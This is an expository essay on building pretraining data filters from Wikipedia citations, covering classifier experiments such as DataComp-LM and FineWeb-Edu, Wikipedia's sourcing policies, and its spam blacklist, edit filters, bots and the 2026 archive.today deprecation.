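The same project ran a controlled experiment of the kind missing for the reference classifier. Its researchers trained fastText classifiers, each on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples, and varied only the positives. They used each classifier to select the top tenth of the same pool of web pages, then trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each selection.

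| Positive examples | Score on the 22 tests |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and popular Reddit explanations | 41.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 |
| Wikipedia articles, Reddit-linked pages and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia articles | 35.7 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 |

*DataComp-LM* did not include pages cited by Wikipedia in its comparison. The most similar set was pages linked from Reddit, which people also chose by linking to them, and it produced the worst result. All three traditional choices did worse than using no classifier. These results don't prove that pages cited by Wikipedia would also do worse, but they remove the main reason for assuming those pages would help, which was the belief that similar collections worked.

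The researchers also tried using links directly, ranking websites by PageRank, which measures how many links a site receives and how well linked the sites linking to it are. Training on the top fifth gave a score of 26.1, compared with 27.8 for a random sample of the whole pool. A site's popularity differs from a citation supporting a specific claim, but the experiment shows that links don't reliably pick out useful training text.

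*DataComp-LM* reports that people's ratings of quality were of limited value in identifying good training data. This weakens part of the appeal of Wikipedia's citations, which is that careful volunteers chose them.

The winning set combined the instruction collection OpenHermes 2.5, written largely by GPT-4, with posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each Reddit question, the researchers took the highest-rated answer, requiring at least three comments and a minimum score. The texts in the set cover many subjects, but nearly all explain something or carry out a request.

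Letting the classifier use pairs of words as well as single words raised the score from 40.0 to 41.0. Keeping the top fifth of pages instead of the top tenth lowered it from 41.0 to 38.7, barely above the result with no classifier.

### Grades written by language models

A developer who can describe a good page in words doesn't need ready-made examples. The simplest approach is to ask a language model to judge every page. *DataComp-LM* tested this with a prompt that asked, among other things, whether the text was well structured and offered useful facts. At the smaller model size, the score rose from 27.5 to 28.6, but the paper's best fastText classifier reached 30.2 and took far less compute to run.

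Most developers now combine the two methods by training a small classifier on a large model's grades, as Meta did in its experiments for Llama 3. For FineWeb-Edu, the best-known example, Hugging Face had Llama 3 grade several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a classifier on those grades, and kept the pages that the classifier scored 3 or higher.

Neither approach is clearly better. *DataComp-LM* compared models of the same size, each trained on about 280 billion tokens from one corpus. On its 22 tests, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9 and the one trained on *DataComp-LM*'s own corpus scored 48.9. Nvidia used both kinds of filter for Nemotron-CC. It scored each page with *DataComp-LM*'s classifier and with others trained on model-written grades, then used the highest score. A page that reads like a good forum answer can therefore get in even if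 it isn't very educational.

Work from 2025 has moved further from reference collections. Mizrahi and colleagues trained a model to predict how similar a page is to the tests used to evaluate the finished language model. Meta-rater combines several measures of quality and learns how much weight to give each.

A developer who uses grades can write the instructions to favor practical advice, whereas a reference classifier reflects whatever mix of subjects Wikipedia's editors happened to cite. But the small classifier can still pick up patterns that nobody asked for.

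### Similarity or quality

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, question whether any of these classifiers measures quality. They start from what a perfect classifier would compute. If p₁(x) is the probability of a page x among the positives, p₀(x) is its probability among ordinary pages, and the training set has equal numbers of each, the ideal score is

s(x) = r(x)/(1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x)

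A page's score depends only on how many times more common pages like it are among the positives than on the ordinary web, so a page can rank highly even if such pages are rare among the positives.

Suppose company home pages make up 5% of cited pages and 10% of ordinary ones, while tables of census results make up 1% of cited pages and 0.02% of ordinary ones. The ratios are 0.5 and 50, which give scores of about 0.33 and 0.98. The classifier scores the census tables much higher, although Wikipedia cites five times as many home pages in this example.

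Nait Saada and colleagues tested the consequences on pages from RedPajama-V2. They built classifiers using several sets of positive examples, including OpenOrca, a set of questions with answers from GPT-4 and its predecessor, and KnowledgePile, a collection of scientific articles and blog posts. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring portions of the corpus.

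Stricter filtering generally raised the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. As the filters became stricter, the models at first got better at predicting the positive examples, as one would expect, but then got worse. With the strictest filters based on OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, they predicted these examples worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus did.

The researchers traced this to differences within the positive set. They divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score and found that stricter filtering improved predictions only for the highest-scoring groups, the ones least like ordinary web text. Those groups were also closest to the ARC-Easy questions. Further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved a model's ARC-Easy score, but training on the whole collection did not.

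The filter thus selected text that resembled the most distinctive part of the positive examples, which happened to suit the test. Nait Saada and colleagues summarize this by saying filtering is about 'removing the "bad", not imitating the "good"'.

To check this, they compared the filter with importance sampling, which tries to reproduce the positive set's full mixture of text. With OpenOrca as the target, importance sampling produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but answered fewer test questions correctly. When the target was ARC-Easy itself, its models did better at both.

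Their last experiment examines what "quality" means. They propose that if one corpus is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean corpus should predict even the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text. This can happen because clean text is easier to learn from. The pattern mostly appeared when they made corpora dirtier by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they ranked real web pages with a classifier based on OpenOrca. They conclude that the classifier measures something closer to similarity of style or subject than to quality.

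They also found that this classifier gave higher scores to shorter documents, whereas the reference classifier in Lucy and colleagues' analysis favored longer ones. Shorter and longer documents can hardly both be better, so at least one of these preferences must come from the choice of positive examples.

A developer who wants a model that answers questions well could still choose to filter, with little reason to care whether the model also gets better at predicting discarded web pages. Filtering does improve test scores, sometimes by a lot. With a better-tuned training procedure, *DataComp-LM*'s filter raised its 6.9-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 25.5%, about chance level, to 38.3%.

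To check whether the filter was simply letting in pages that contain the test questions, the researchers removed the overlaps they could find with MMLU and retrained the model. Its score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. The filter may still favour pages written like test answers, which would help on tests without making the text better for other purposes.

Nait Saada and colleagues did not use cited pages as positives in any of their experiments. If their account also holds for cited pages, a reference classifier shifts a corpus towards the kinds of source most characteristic of Wikipedia, such as match reports and concert reviews, and its value depends on how useful those sources are for the task. The poor results on PIQA and HellaSwag may then reflect a mismatch between Wikipedia's sources and everyday life more than any fault in the writing.

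## What a Wikipedia citation says about a page

A reference classifier gives every cited page the same positive label regardless of why it was cited, although the editor who added the citation was making a much narrower claim about the page.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a source that "directly supports" the material in the article, meaning that the information appears explicitly in the source. An editor who cites the lime firm's guide for a drying time in the article on mortar is claiming that the guide gives that time and is a suitable source for it. The editor makes no claim about the rest of the guide or the quality of its prose, and may not have read past the relevant paragraph.

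Wikipedia's verifiability policy doesn't require editors to establish that a statement is true. An earlier version said "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". Editors may not add a fact they are sure of unless a reliable source has published it. When reliable sources disagree, editors are supposed to report what each one says, so two cited pages can contradict each other and both become positive examples.

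The claim also usually applies to only part of a page. Under the policy, editors should give page numbers or a section where possible, because a source is often a short passage in a longer work. But the classifier averages every word on the page. If an editor cites a 1,000-word match report for the attendance figure, perhaps ten of those words relate to the citation.

Editors must provide citations for quotations, for contentious statements about living people, and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Other statements often go uncited. In *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026) extracted sentences from 6,508 "featured" articles, which English Wikipedia's editors have chosen as their best work, and found that about 43% of the sentences had no citation. A good web page on how to mix mortar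 may therefore go uncited because nobody disputes what it explains.

### Which sources the rules allow

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors should use independent, published sources with a reputation for checking facts. The policy ranks peer-reviewed research highest for subjects such as history and medicine, but also allows textbooks, books from respected publishers, mainstream magazines and reputable newspapers. A separate guideline on reliable sources covers particular types in more detail, and the policy takes priority if the two conflict.

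A source's reliability depends on the statement it is cited for. A publisher's website is a good source for a book's existence but a poor one for its quality.

Personal websites, most blogs, forum posts and company pages count as self-published, and the policy largely rules them out. It makes an exception for established experts whose work in the field has already appeared in reliable, independent publications. The lime guide would be an acceptable source for drying times only under that exception.

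This rule is probably the main reason that editors seldom cite blogs, and therefore that Lucy and colleagues' reference classifier gave blogs low scores. It excludes even well-written blogs, because nobody independent checks them before publication.

Some sources come up for argument again and again. Since 2018, English Wikipedia's editors have kept a list of these "perennial" sources that summarises past discussions and sorts the sources into five categories. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, counted the web domains in each category in March 2023:

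| Category | What it means for editors | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Normally acceptable in its area of expertise | 184 |
| No consensus | Depends on the case | 137 |
| Generally unreliable | Normally not to be used | 178 |
| Deprecated | Prohibited with few exceptions | 125 |
| Blacklisted | Wikipedia's software refuses to save the link | 569 |

Wikipedia's list of perennial sources includes only sources that editors have repeatedly discussed, and it is not meant as a complete catalogue of good and bad ones. It covers a tiny part of what Wikipedia cites. D'Ignazi and colleagues found 376,566 domains in the edit histories of the articles they studied, across all languages. The lime firm's site would almost certainly not be on the list.

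Editors deprecate a source when they formally decide, through a public discussion, that it fails the guideline in nearly all circumstances. The first was the British newspaper the *Daily Mail*, in 2017. According to Wikipedia's information page on deprecated sources, a bot typically undoes new links to a deprecated source when the person adding them is unregistered or has an account less than seven days old. Other editors see a warning they can dismiss. The page's guidance is to review each existing citation rather than remove them indiscriminately, so some remain.

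### Hard cases

Citations that follow Wikipedia's rules but point to unusual pages produce the largest difference between what an editor asserts and what a classifier learns.

If the lime firm became well known enough to have its own Wikipedia article, an editor could cite the firm's website for its founding year, because the policy lets self-published sources support uncontroversial statements about themselves. The citation would show only that the firm gives that year. But the classifier would receive the whole "About us" page as a positive example, including words such as "our", "customers" and "delivery". These words may gain little weight, because they are also common on ordinary pages.

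An article about a hoax may cite the hoax itself. Editors can cite even a deprecated source to show what it claimed, and the page is then cited as containing a falsehood. The classifier can't distinguish this page from the newspaper report that debunks it, because both are positive examples. Both raise the scores of the words they share, mostly words about the hoax's subject.

Databases raise a different problem, since their pages have very little prose. Crunchbase publishes company profiles, and users supply much of the data. Wikipedia editors deprecated it as a source in 2019 but agreed to keep allowing links to it outside footnotes. A developer who collects every web address in an article, as Weber and colleagues may have done, would pick up Crunchbase profiles that editors had rejected as sources. A classifier trained to favor such pages would learn to reward field labels such as "founded"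 and "headquarters".

Under the policy, editors should not reject a source because it is expensive or difficult to access, so many cited newspaper and journal articles are behind paywalls. A program without a subscription may receive only the headline, two sentences and a request to log in, and the classifier then trains on that text instead of the full article the editor read. The training rule described earlier divides the correction to each word by the length of the page. If a 40-word login notice and a 1,200-word article start with the same score, each word in the notice therefore receives 30 times the correction of a word in the article. The word "subscribe" could come to raise a page's score as a result, though login notices among the negative examples would counteract this, and cleaning the text may remove some of these notices.

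Most dead pages do little harm, because their addresses return nothing or an error that the developer can discard. An address with a new owner is more harmful. The domain dailymail.com once belonged to the *Charleston Daily Mail*, an American newspaper with no connection to the British *Daily Mail*. According to Wikipedia's information page on deprecated sources, reference links to the American paper are still in place. A program that follows one of them could reach the British paper's site and learn its tabloid vocabulary from a citation meant for the American paper.

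A classifier would learn the same vocabulary from *Daily Mail* links that editors have reviewed and kept. It also can't account for ratings that change over time. Editors rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020 and generally unreliable since November 2022, when it began publishing AI-written articles with many errors, but a cited CNET page from either period is a positive example.

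### What Wikipedia cites, in numbers

How much these cases matter depends on how common they are. *Wikipedia Citations* (Singh, West and Colavizza, 2020), the first large count, is a dataset of 29.3 million citations from 6.1 million English articles, or nearly five per article.

In *Wikipedia Citations*, Kokash and Colavizza (2024) turned this one-off project into software that anyone can run on a new snapshot. They found 40.7 million citations in February 2023 and 44.8 million a year later. The software sorts citations by simple rules. It labels a citation a journal article if it has an identifier from a medical database, or if it has a DOI (the standard identifier for research papers) and is formatted as a journal or conference paper. It labels a citation a book if it has an ISBN, and a news item if it links to any of 22,646 listed news domains.

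| Type of source, February 2024 | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 2.2 million | 5.0% |
| Books | 3.3 million | 7.3% |
| News | 11.0 million | 24.5% |
| Everything else | 28.3 million | 63.2% |

Kokash and Colavizza describe the first three types as generally trustworthy, which gives a "reliable" share of 36.8%. That figure depends on the assumption that most news outlets check their facts. It does not measure the reliability of the remaining 63%, which includes some books and papers without identifiers. The researchers looked up 2.4 million citations that appeared to be of this kind and found matches for 38%.

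The table helps explain the results in the previous section. Wikipedia has a reputation for scholarly sourcing because it cites journals and books, but these make up only about an eighth of its citations, and the text of many books is not on any web page. News is cited twice as often and is mostly online, and the reference classifier in Lucy and colleagues' study favoured news pages more than pages on any other topic.

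The count for February 2023 is also close to the 38 million addresses that Weber and colleagues extracted that spring. This makes it a little more likely that they collected only footnotes, though some citations have no web address.

A few sites appear in many articles. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, checked 6.5 million English articles from March 2022 and found that 20% cited at least one of the 356 domains then on the perennial list. Most other sites appear rarely. In the seven largest language editions that D'Ignazi and colleagues studied, the edit histories of articles about climate change contained an average of 58,671 addresses from 15,363 domains, or fewer than four addresses per domain. A random sample of addresses would give a classifier many training pages from the big news sites and one page each from thousands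 of others.

### How much is unreliable

Baigutanova and colleagues also tracked the quality of references from 2010 to 2020. They took every non-bot revision of 20,000 random articles and the 10,000 most viewed ones, and calculated the share of citations that pointed to deprecated or blacklisted domains. This share stayed below 1% throughout. In the random articles, it began to fall in 2018, the year editors set up the perennial list.

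The share of all articles citing at least one of these domains fell from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% in March 2022. For comparison, the share citing any of 791 misleading news sites from a list compiled outside Wikipedia was 0.65% at both dates. So the improvement seems to come from editors acting on their own list, and there is no sign of a general decline in bad sources.

Editors also removed risky references faster after listing the source. The median time from adding a reference to removing it fell from about 146 days in the year before the source was listed to about 45 days in the year after. Neither figure includes references that nobody removed.

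These results probably understate how often Wikipedia cites unreliable sources. The researchers searched for only 54 deprecated or blacklisted domains, while the March 2023 count has 694, perhaps partly because a single entry on the list covers many domains. They also excluded the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* from their main analysis because editors had argued over the status of both papers. Most unreliable sites have never been on the list.

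The researchers also didn't check whether a source supports the statement it is attached to, which is all an editor asserts by citing it. A respectable newspaper article that doesn't mention the fact would pass their test. Readers rarely catch such errors, since only about 0.3% of page visitors click on a citation, according to research that Baigutanova and colleagues cite.

Deprecated sources are a fairly minor concern for a developer. If they make up 1% of cited pages, a training set of 300,000 pages would contain 3,000 of them, too few to have much influence on common words. The hard cases involving company pages, databases and paywalls are a bigger concern. They come from sources that Wikipedia permits, so a count of unreliable domains doesn't detect them.

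Machine-written articles could matter more outside English. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) applied filters designed for messy web text to every Wikipedia except the English one. A near-duplicate filter affected 28% of the articles, largely in editions written mostly by bots. It removed 80% of the 6.1 million articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines.

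The researchers examined the articles' text, not their sources. But a bot that writes thousands of articles from a template probably cites the same few databases in all of them. A reference classifier built from such an edition would learn what those databases look like. References invented by a chatbot are less of a problem, because an address that never existed provides no text to train on.

### When a citation is stronger evidence

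Some citations tell us more about a source than others. One way to compare them is to ask how much more likely we would be to see the same facts if the source were reliable than if it were not. If L₁, L₂ and so on are these ratios for separate pieces of evidence, then

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × …

The ratios multiply like this only if the pieces of evidence are independent.

Suppose an editor is four times as likely to cite a reliable site as an unreliable one, and that we start with even odds. One citation then raises the odds that the site is reliable to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Citations by three unconnected editors in unrelated articles raise them to 64 to 1, or about 98%. If all three accounts belong to the site's owner, or if two of the editors copied the link from the first, the odds stay at about 4 to 1.

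Lasting five years on an article nobody reads is likewise almost no evidence that a link is good, because a bad link would have lasted there too. On a busy article, a good link might survive 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, making the good link nine times as likely to survive. The number of revisions a link has survived should therefore be a better guide to its quality than its age. Revision counts vary widely between articles. In the large editions that D'Ignazi and colleagues studied, articles about climate change had 269 revisions on average, compared with 43 for biology.

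D'Ignazi and colleagues tested whether editors' behaviour reveals which sources are reliable. They collected the full edit histories of 84,027 English articles on climate change, COVID-19, biology, history and media, along with the versions in other languages. For each domain they calculated 52 measures of how many articles had cited it, how long it had stayed, and who had added or removed it. One of them, "self-permanence", is

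days the domain has been in the article / days since an editor first added it

averaged over all the articles that have ever cited the domain. A link that an editor added 1,000 days ago and another removed after 30 days scores 0.03.

They then trained a model to predict whether the perennial list classed a domain as generally reliable or put it in the unreliable group, which combined generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted domains. They tested it on each domain after training it on all the others. With all five topics combined, the English model identified 82% of the unreliable domains, and 89% of the domains it flagged were unreliable. It was less dependable when it labelled a domain reliable, since 24% of those domains were in the unreliable group.

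In the researchers' detailed analysis of climate change, a domain was more likely to be reliable if it stayed in articles longer, measured in either days or revisions. The most informative measure was who made the final removal, since domains usually removed by registered editors were more likely to be unreliable.

Appearing in many articles was not enough for a site to be classified as reliable. Editors added links to Twitter to many articles about climate change, but registered editors soon removed them, and the model correctly classified Twitter as unreliable.

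The model's mistakes show that links can survive even when their sources are unreliable. It classified ResearchGate, a site where academics upload their papers, as reliable, although the perennial list does not. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that editors keep these links because they lead to free copies of peer-reviewed work. The model also classified YouTube, which appeared in 644 climate change articles, and the film database IMDb as reliable. Links to such sites may survive because they are useful or because nobody objects to them.

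The result is partly circular. Once a source is on the list, editors remove it faster, and its short life then predicts that it is on the list. To check this, the researchers retrained the model on edits made before July 2018, when the list had not yet affected editors' behaviour. The model performed noticeably worse but could still distinguish the two groups, so survival carried some information apart from the list's effect.

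The model did much worse against an outside standard, the ratings of news outlets by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Only 32% of the outlets it flagged had low credibility ratings. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because Wikipedia's editors consider that website itself unreliable and its ratings agree only weakly with theirs. Still, survival seems to predict what Wikipedia's editors think of a site better than it predicts reliability by other standards.

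Retracted papers are a useful check on how long flawed sources stay cited on Wikipedia, because a retraction is a public record that something is wrong with the source. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) reports that editors take a median of 3.68 years to correct a citation to a retracted paper. Corrections came sooner when a bot had flagged the citation or the paper was free to read. They came later when other academics had cited the paper often, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

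There is less evidence on who adds a citation. D'Ignazi and colleagues counted the users who had added each domain, but none of these counts was among the six most informative measures for climate change. They didn't test whether those users were connected, which is what matters if someone is planting links.

An editor's experience is not a dependable sign of a good reference either. Baigutanova and colleagues compared similar edits by experienced editors and novices, and found that experienced editors reduced the share of risky references slightly more in the most viewed articles, while novices reduced it more in random articles.

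A developer could choose better positive examples by requiring, for instance, that a citation had survived 50 revisions or that several long-standing editors had cited the same site. This would take the full edit history, since a snapshot contains only the current version of each article. The published descriptions of LLaMA's and RedPajama's classifiers mention no such selection, so a link added the day before the snapshot could count as much as one ten years old. Stricter selection would yield more trustworthy sources, but not necessarily better prose. For example, a table of census results that hundreds of unconnected editors have cited for a decade would pass these tests, though it contains little prose.

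## How Wikipedia restricts links and blocks spam

A snapshot of Wikipedia contains only the links that its editors and software have allowed. Volunteers use their judgement to apply written rules, and programs block or remove some links automatically. Volunteers set up many of these controls to stop people using Wikipedia to climb the search rankings, long before its links played a part in training language models.

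### Footnotes and the "External links" list

The verifiability policy governs footnotes, and a separate guideline covers the "External links" list near the end of an article. The list is optional, and editors normally don't put external links in an article's running text.

That guideline normally allows links to the official website of the article's subject, to a legal copy of the book or recording the article is about, and to accurate material that would help readers but can't go into the article, for example because of copyright. Editors should normally avoid linking to pages that exist mainly to sell something, pages that require payment or registration, social media, most blogs, and most wikis that anyone can edit. They should also normally avoid links that mainly promote a website. A subject's official website is largely exempt from these restrictions.

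Wikipedia has separate rules for footnotes and for the list of external links, and a page can be acceptable under one but not the other. A newspaper article behind a paywall is acceptable in a footnote but doesn't normally belong in the list. Crunchbase, the database of company profiles, is acceptable in the list but doesn't normally belong in a footnote.

The lime firm's guide would be hard to justify under both sets of rules, because it is self-published and promotes a product. If the firm had its own article, though, its home page could go in the list without anyone judging whether it was reliable.

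### Citation spam and conflicts of interest

Volunteers in WikiProject Spam have searched for promotional links since 2005. They look for advertisements written as articles, ordinary link spam, and citation spam, which consists of references that "serve primarily to promote the author or the work being referenced" (MER-C, Mabeenot and Bri, 2019, *WikiProject Spam, revisited*).

Wikipedia's spam guideline describes the usual pattern of citation spam, in which one contributor inserts the same reference into many articles. The guideline also counts it as spam when academics edit mainly to cite their own papers, or when people replace a working or dead link with one to their own site.

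The definition depends on the purpose of an edit, which isn't always clear from the edit itself. If the owner of the lime firm adds the guide to the articles on mortar, plaster, brickwork and limewash in one afternoon, without changing any of the text, the pattern reveals the purpose. But a single footnote after a sentence about drying times looks the same whether the owner or a retired bricklayer added it. Editors can still remove the owner's footnote under the rules on sources, because the guide is a weak source, and they don't need to know who added it.

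Under Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, a person has a conflict when they write about themselves, their family, friends, clients or employers, or about their financial and other relationships. The term describes the person's situation and doesn't imply dishonesty. Under a related rule in the external links guideline, people should avoid linking to a site they own, maintain or represent, even if the link would otherwise be acceptable, and should suggest it on the article's talk page instead.

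Paid editors face stricter rules. In June 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, changed its terms of use to ban undisclosed paid editing. The Signpost (2014), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reported that the ban took effect immediately on all the foundation's sites, although each project can adopt a different disclosure policy if its editors agree on one.

Paid editors must disclose who is paying them, who the client is, and any other relevant relationship. They can do so on their user page, on the article's talk page or in the edit summary. The Signpost (2019) explained that even after disclosing, they are "very strongly discouraged" from editing articles directly and should propose changes on talk pages, where another editor can review them with the conflict of interest in mind.

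The lime firm's owner can therefore legitimately seek a citation by disclosing the connection, proposing the citation and letting somebody else decide. Similarly, Wikipedia's expert editors page welcomes academic specialists but asks them not to use the encyclopedia to promote their own papers. They may cite their own work if it is relevant and they do so sparingly.

MER-C, an administrator who has fought spam for many years, considers the disclosure rule pointless for ordinary readers. To find out whether someone paid for an article, a reader would have to check its whole history, its talk page and the user pages of every significant contributor. A developer has the same problem on a larger scale. The text of an article in a snapshot doesn't show who added each footnote, so a program can't exclude citations added by people with a conflict of interest.

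### The spam blacklist

Such rules work only if people obey them or other editors notice violations. The software enforces the spam blacklist automatically by refusing to save listed links. English Wikipedia has its own list, and a global list, kept on the coordinating site Meta-Wiki, applies to every Wikimedia project.

Each entry is a regular expression, a formula for matching text. To block an invented domain belonging to the lime firm, an administrator could add this line:

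`\blimeputty\.example\b`

Here `\b` marks the edge of a word and `\.` stands for a full stop. The pattern matches every page on the site, including addresses that start with "www" or "shop". It doesn't match freshlimeputty.example, where no word edge comes before "lime", but it does match fresh-limeputty.example, because a hyphen ends a word. That second site might belong to somebody else, so an administrator has to write patterns carefully.

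When an editor tries to save a page, the software does the following:

1. It lists the outside links in the new version and ignores any that the page already contained.
2. It sets aside links that match the whitelist, a list of permitted exceptions.
3. It compares the remaining links with the patterns on the local and global blacklists.
4. If it finds a match, it refuses the whole edit and shows the editor an error message.

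According to Wikipedia's spam blacklist guideline, the blacklist applies only to clickable links and to addresses in edit summaries, so an editor can usually still save a blocked address as plain text. A program that searches an article for anything shaped like a web address could pick up that text, though such cases are probably rare in articles.

The software also checks a newer list called Special:BlockedExternalDomains, which contains plain domain names instead of patterns. A domain name is easier to write correctly and faster to look up, but it always blocks the whole domain, while a pattern can block just one section of a site.

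### Getting on the list and off it

Anyone may propose an entry on the blacklist's talk page, but only administrators can add it. One reason, according to the documentation for *SpamBlacklist*, the MediaWiki extension that checks the patterns, is that a careless pattern could match every address on the web and a malicious one could crash the program that reads it.

The person proposing a blacklist entry should provide compelling evidence, preferably links to the individual edits that added the spam. The guideline treats blacklisting as a last resort, so editors should first consider whether they could solve the problem by restricting who can edit the affected article, blocking one user, or briefly blocking a few users to allow a conversation.

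Anyone, including a site's owner, can ask on the same talk page for an entry to be removed, again with compelling evidence. The guideline's examples are a hijacked domain that has returned to its rightful owner and a site that has dealt with its copyright violations. An editor who needs only one page can ask for it to be whitelisted, which leaves the rest of the domain blocked.

Most entries are spam sites. The lists also contain redirection services, which turn one address into another and would let spammers disguise a blocked link, and sites that people have repeatedly posted to shock readers. Editors have added others after a separate discussion, sometimes for reasons unrelated to spam. Wikipedia's information page on deprecated sources gives the reasons for several well-known cases:

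| Site | Year of the blacklist request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breitbart News | 2018 | Persistent abuse |
| Infowars | 2018 | Persistent abuse |
| Best Gore | 2021 | Shock site with no credibility |
| Healthline | 2023 | Incorrect and sometimes dangerous medical information |
| The Heritage Foundation | 2025 | Evidence that it planned to expose editors' identities |

Wikipedia can block links to a site for reasons that have little to do with spam. Editors blocked links to the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, as a security measure, because of evidence that it planned to publish the identities of Wikipedia's editors. Separately, they found that it promotes disinformation and deprecated it in 2025.

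The guideline doesn't give the size of either blacklist. The earlier figure of 569 blacklisted domains in March 2023 counts only those on the list of perennial sources, which leaves out ordinary spam sites that nobody has argued about. Counting the lines in a blacklist wouldn't show how many domains it blocks either, because one pattern can cover many domains.

Blacklisting a spammer's site hinders them more than blocking their account. MER-C pointed out in 2011 that a new account is free, whereas evading the blacklist means buying a new domain. All two hundred of the lime firm's pages are on one site, so one blacklist entry would prevent new links to any of them.

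Common Crawl could still capture pages that Wikipedia has blacklisted, and a reference classifier could still score them highly, so they could end up in a training corpus.

Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, follows different rules from Wikipedia and allows a rough comparison. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports an analysis by Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis at Cornell Tech, who found 34 citations to Infowars in Grokipedia and none in Wikipedia. Grokipedia also had 42 citations to the white nationalist forum Stormfront. Wikipedia's blacklist doesn't explain the whole difference, since a language model wrote Grokipedia's articles and people chose Wikipedia's sources. Still, a reference classifier trained on the pages Grokipedia cites would have noticeably different positive examples.

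### Links that are already in articles

The software checks only links that an edit adds, so blacklisting a domain doesn't remove existing links. Somebody has to find and delete those, by hand or with a program. Until they finish, a new snapshot will still contain links to the blocked domain.

The largest recent case is archive.today, which stores copies of web pages. Editors had used it nearly 700,000 times on English Wikipedia, mostly so that readers would still have a copy of a source if the original page disappeared. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) describes how they came to give it up.

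In January 2026, Hacker News users reported a suspicious script on the page where archive.today asks visitors to prove they are human. The script made visitors' computers send requests to a small blog in an attempt to overload it. According to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*, the blog's author, Jani Patokallio, had written about the hidden identity of the people behind archive.today.

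More than 200 Wikipedia editors took part in a formal discussion about archive.today that opened on February 7. Those in favour of acting said Wikipedia shouldn't send readers to a site that runs malicious code in their browsers. Under the external links guideline, editors should already avoid linking to such sites. The main objection was that some sources survive only as copies on archive.today, so removing the links would leave statements that nobody could check.

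On February 18 editors found evidence that the operator had replaced one of the operator's own aliases with the blogger's name in some of the stored pages. The discussion ended two days later with a decision to deprecate the site, remove links to it, and eventually blacklist it.

In the comments on Mitchsavl's article, one editor called the blacklisting censorship. Mitchsavl replied that checking a statement depends on trusting its source, and that someone willing to alter archived pages in a dispute could alter many more with an automated tool. Another editor objected that a single incident in unusual circumstances didn't show that the operator tampered with pages in general. Mitchsavl cited the operator's history with Wikipedia in response. Editors had blacklisted the site in 2013, partly because an unapproved bot was adding links to it, and reversed that decision in 2016.

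French Wikipedia soon put archive.today on its own blacklist. A Meta-Wiki administrator refused to add the site to the global blacklist, because too many projects used it and English Wikipedia's decision alone wasn't enough. A developer who took snapshots of several language editions that spring could therefore have found archive.today accepted in one and blocked in another.

None of this was a judgement on the pages that archive.today had copied. A footnote often links to both a newspaper article and its stored copy, and deleting the link to the copy leaves the newspaper as the source. A developer's program that collects both links might download the same article twice, or it might receive only the page where visitors must prove they are human.

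### Filters, bots and patrols

Wikipedia also has several controls that are milder than the blacklist but stricter than relying on an ordinary editor's judgement. An edit filter is a rule that checks an edit when someone tries to save it. It can check link addresses and other details, such as the age of the account. The administrators who write the filter choose whether it records the edit, warns the editor or blocks the edit.

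Editors used the milder options for Grokipedia. According to The Chenab Times, an Indian regional outlet, by October 31, 2025 they had set up filters that warned people adding Grokipedia links or logged the attempt. An editor who ignores a warning can still save the link, and it will be in the next snapshot unless someone removes it first.

XLinkBot, which undoes new links to deprecated sources, has one list for links in general and another for references, according to Wikipedia's information page on deprecated sources. It can therefore reject a Crunchbase footnote but leave a Crunchbase link at the end of an article. Because it ignores all but the newest accounts, someone planting links could avoid it by registering and waiting a week, although a filter might still produce a warning.

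Another program, COIBot, reports suspicious links for people to investigate. In 2011 it made 98% of the edits to WikiProject Spam's pages. The project had 371 members at the time, but MER-C said a handful of specialists did a good share of the reporting. MER-C's method was to identify all the domains a spammer owned and then remove every link to them. Deleting only the bad links one happens to notice leaves the spammer free to add more.

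Other volunteers watch the feed of recent changes, check newly created articles, or keep a watchlist of articles they care about, but their attention is limited. By 2019 MER-C had stopped pursuing link spam because it was no longer worth the time, and had moved on to advertisements that closely imitate real articles. MER-C didn't know whether link spam had grown or shrunk since 2011, but described the worst offenders as increasingly sophisticated, with some posting from hacked computers. Administrators had also just blocked two volunteers for corruptly approving spam when they checked new articles.

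The blacklist and the bots work well against known domains, but they can't stop one that nobody has reported. If the lime firm's owner uses an established account to add one plausible footnote, the automated checks will probably miss it. The footnote will then stay unless someone reads the sentence, follows the link and objects.

### Nofollow

Search engines tend to rank a page higher when many well-known sites link to it, so a link from Wikipedia was worth having even if no reader clicked on it. In 2005, Google and the blogging service Blogger proposed nofollow, a way to remove this benefit, to discourage spam in blog comments. A website adds `rel="nofollow"` to the code of a link, and search engines that support the setting don't count the link when ranking the page it leads to.

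English Wikipedia applied nofollow to its external links in early 2007. MER-C and colleagues say the change helped the volunteers by limiting the incentive to use Wikipedia for search engine optimisation. Some incentive remained, because readers can still follow the links and a citation in an encyclopedia makes a firm look respectable. Four years later, ordinary link spam was still the kind MER-C encountered most often.

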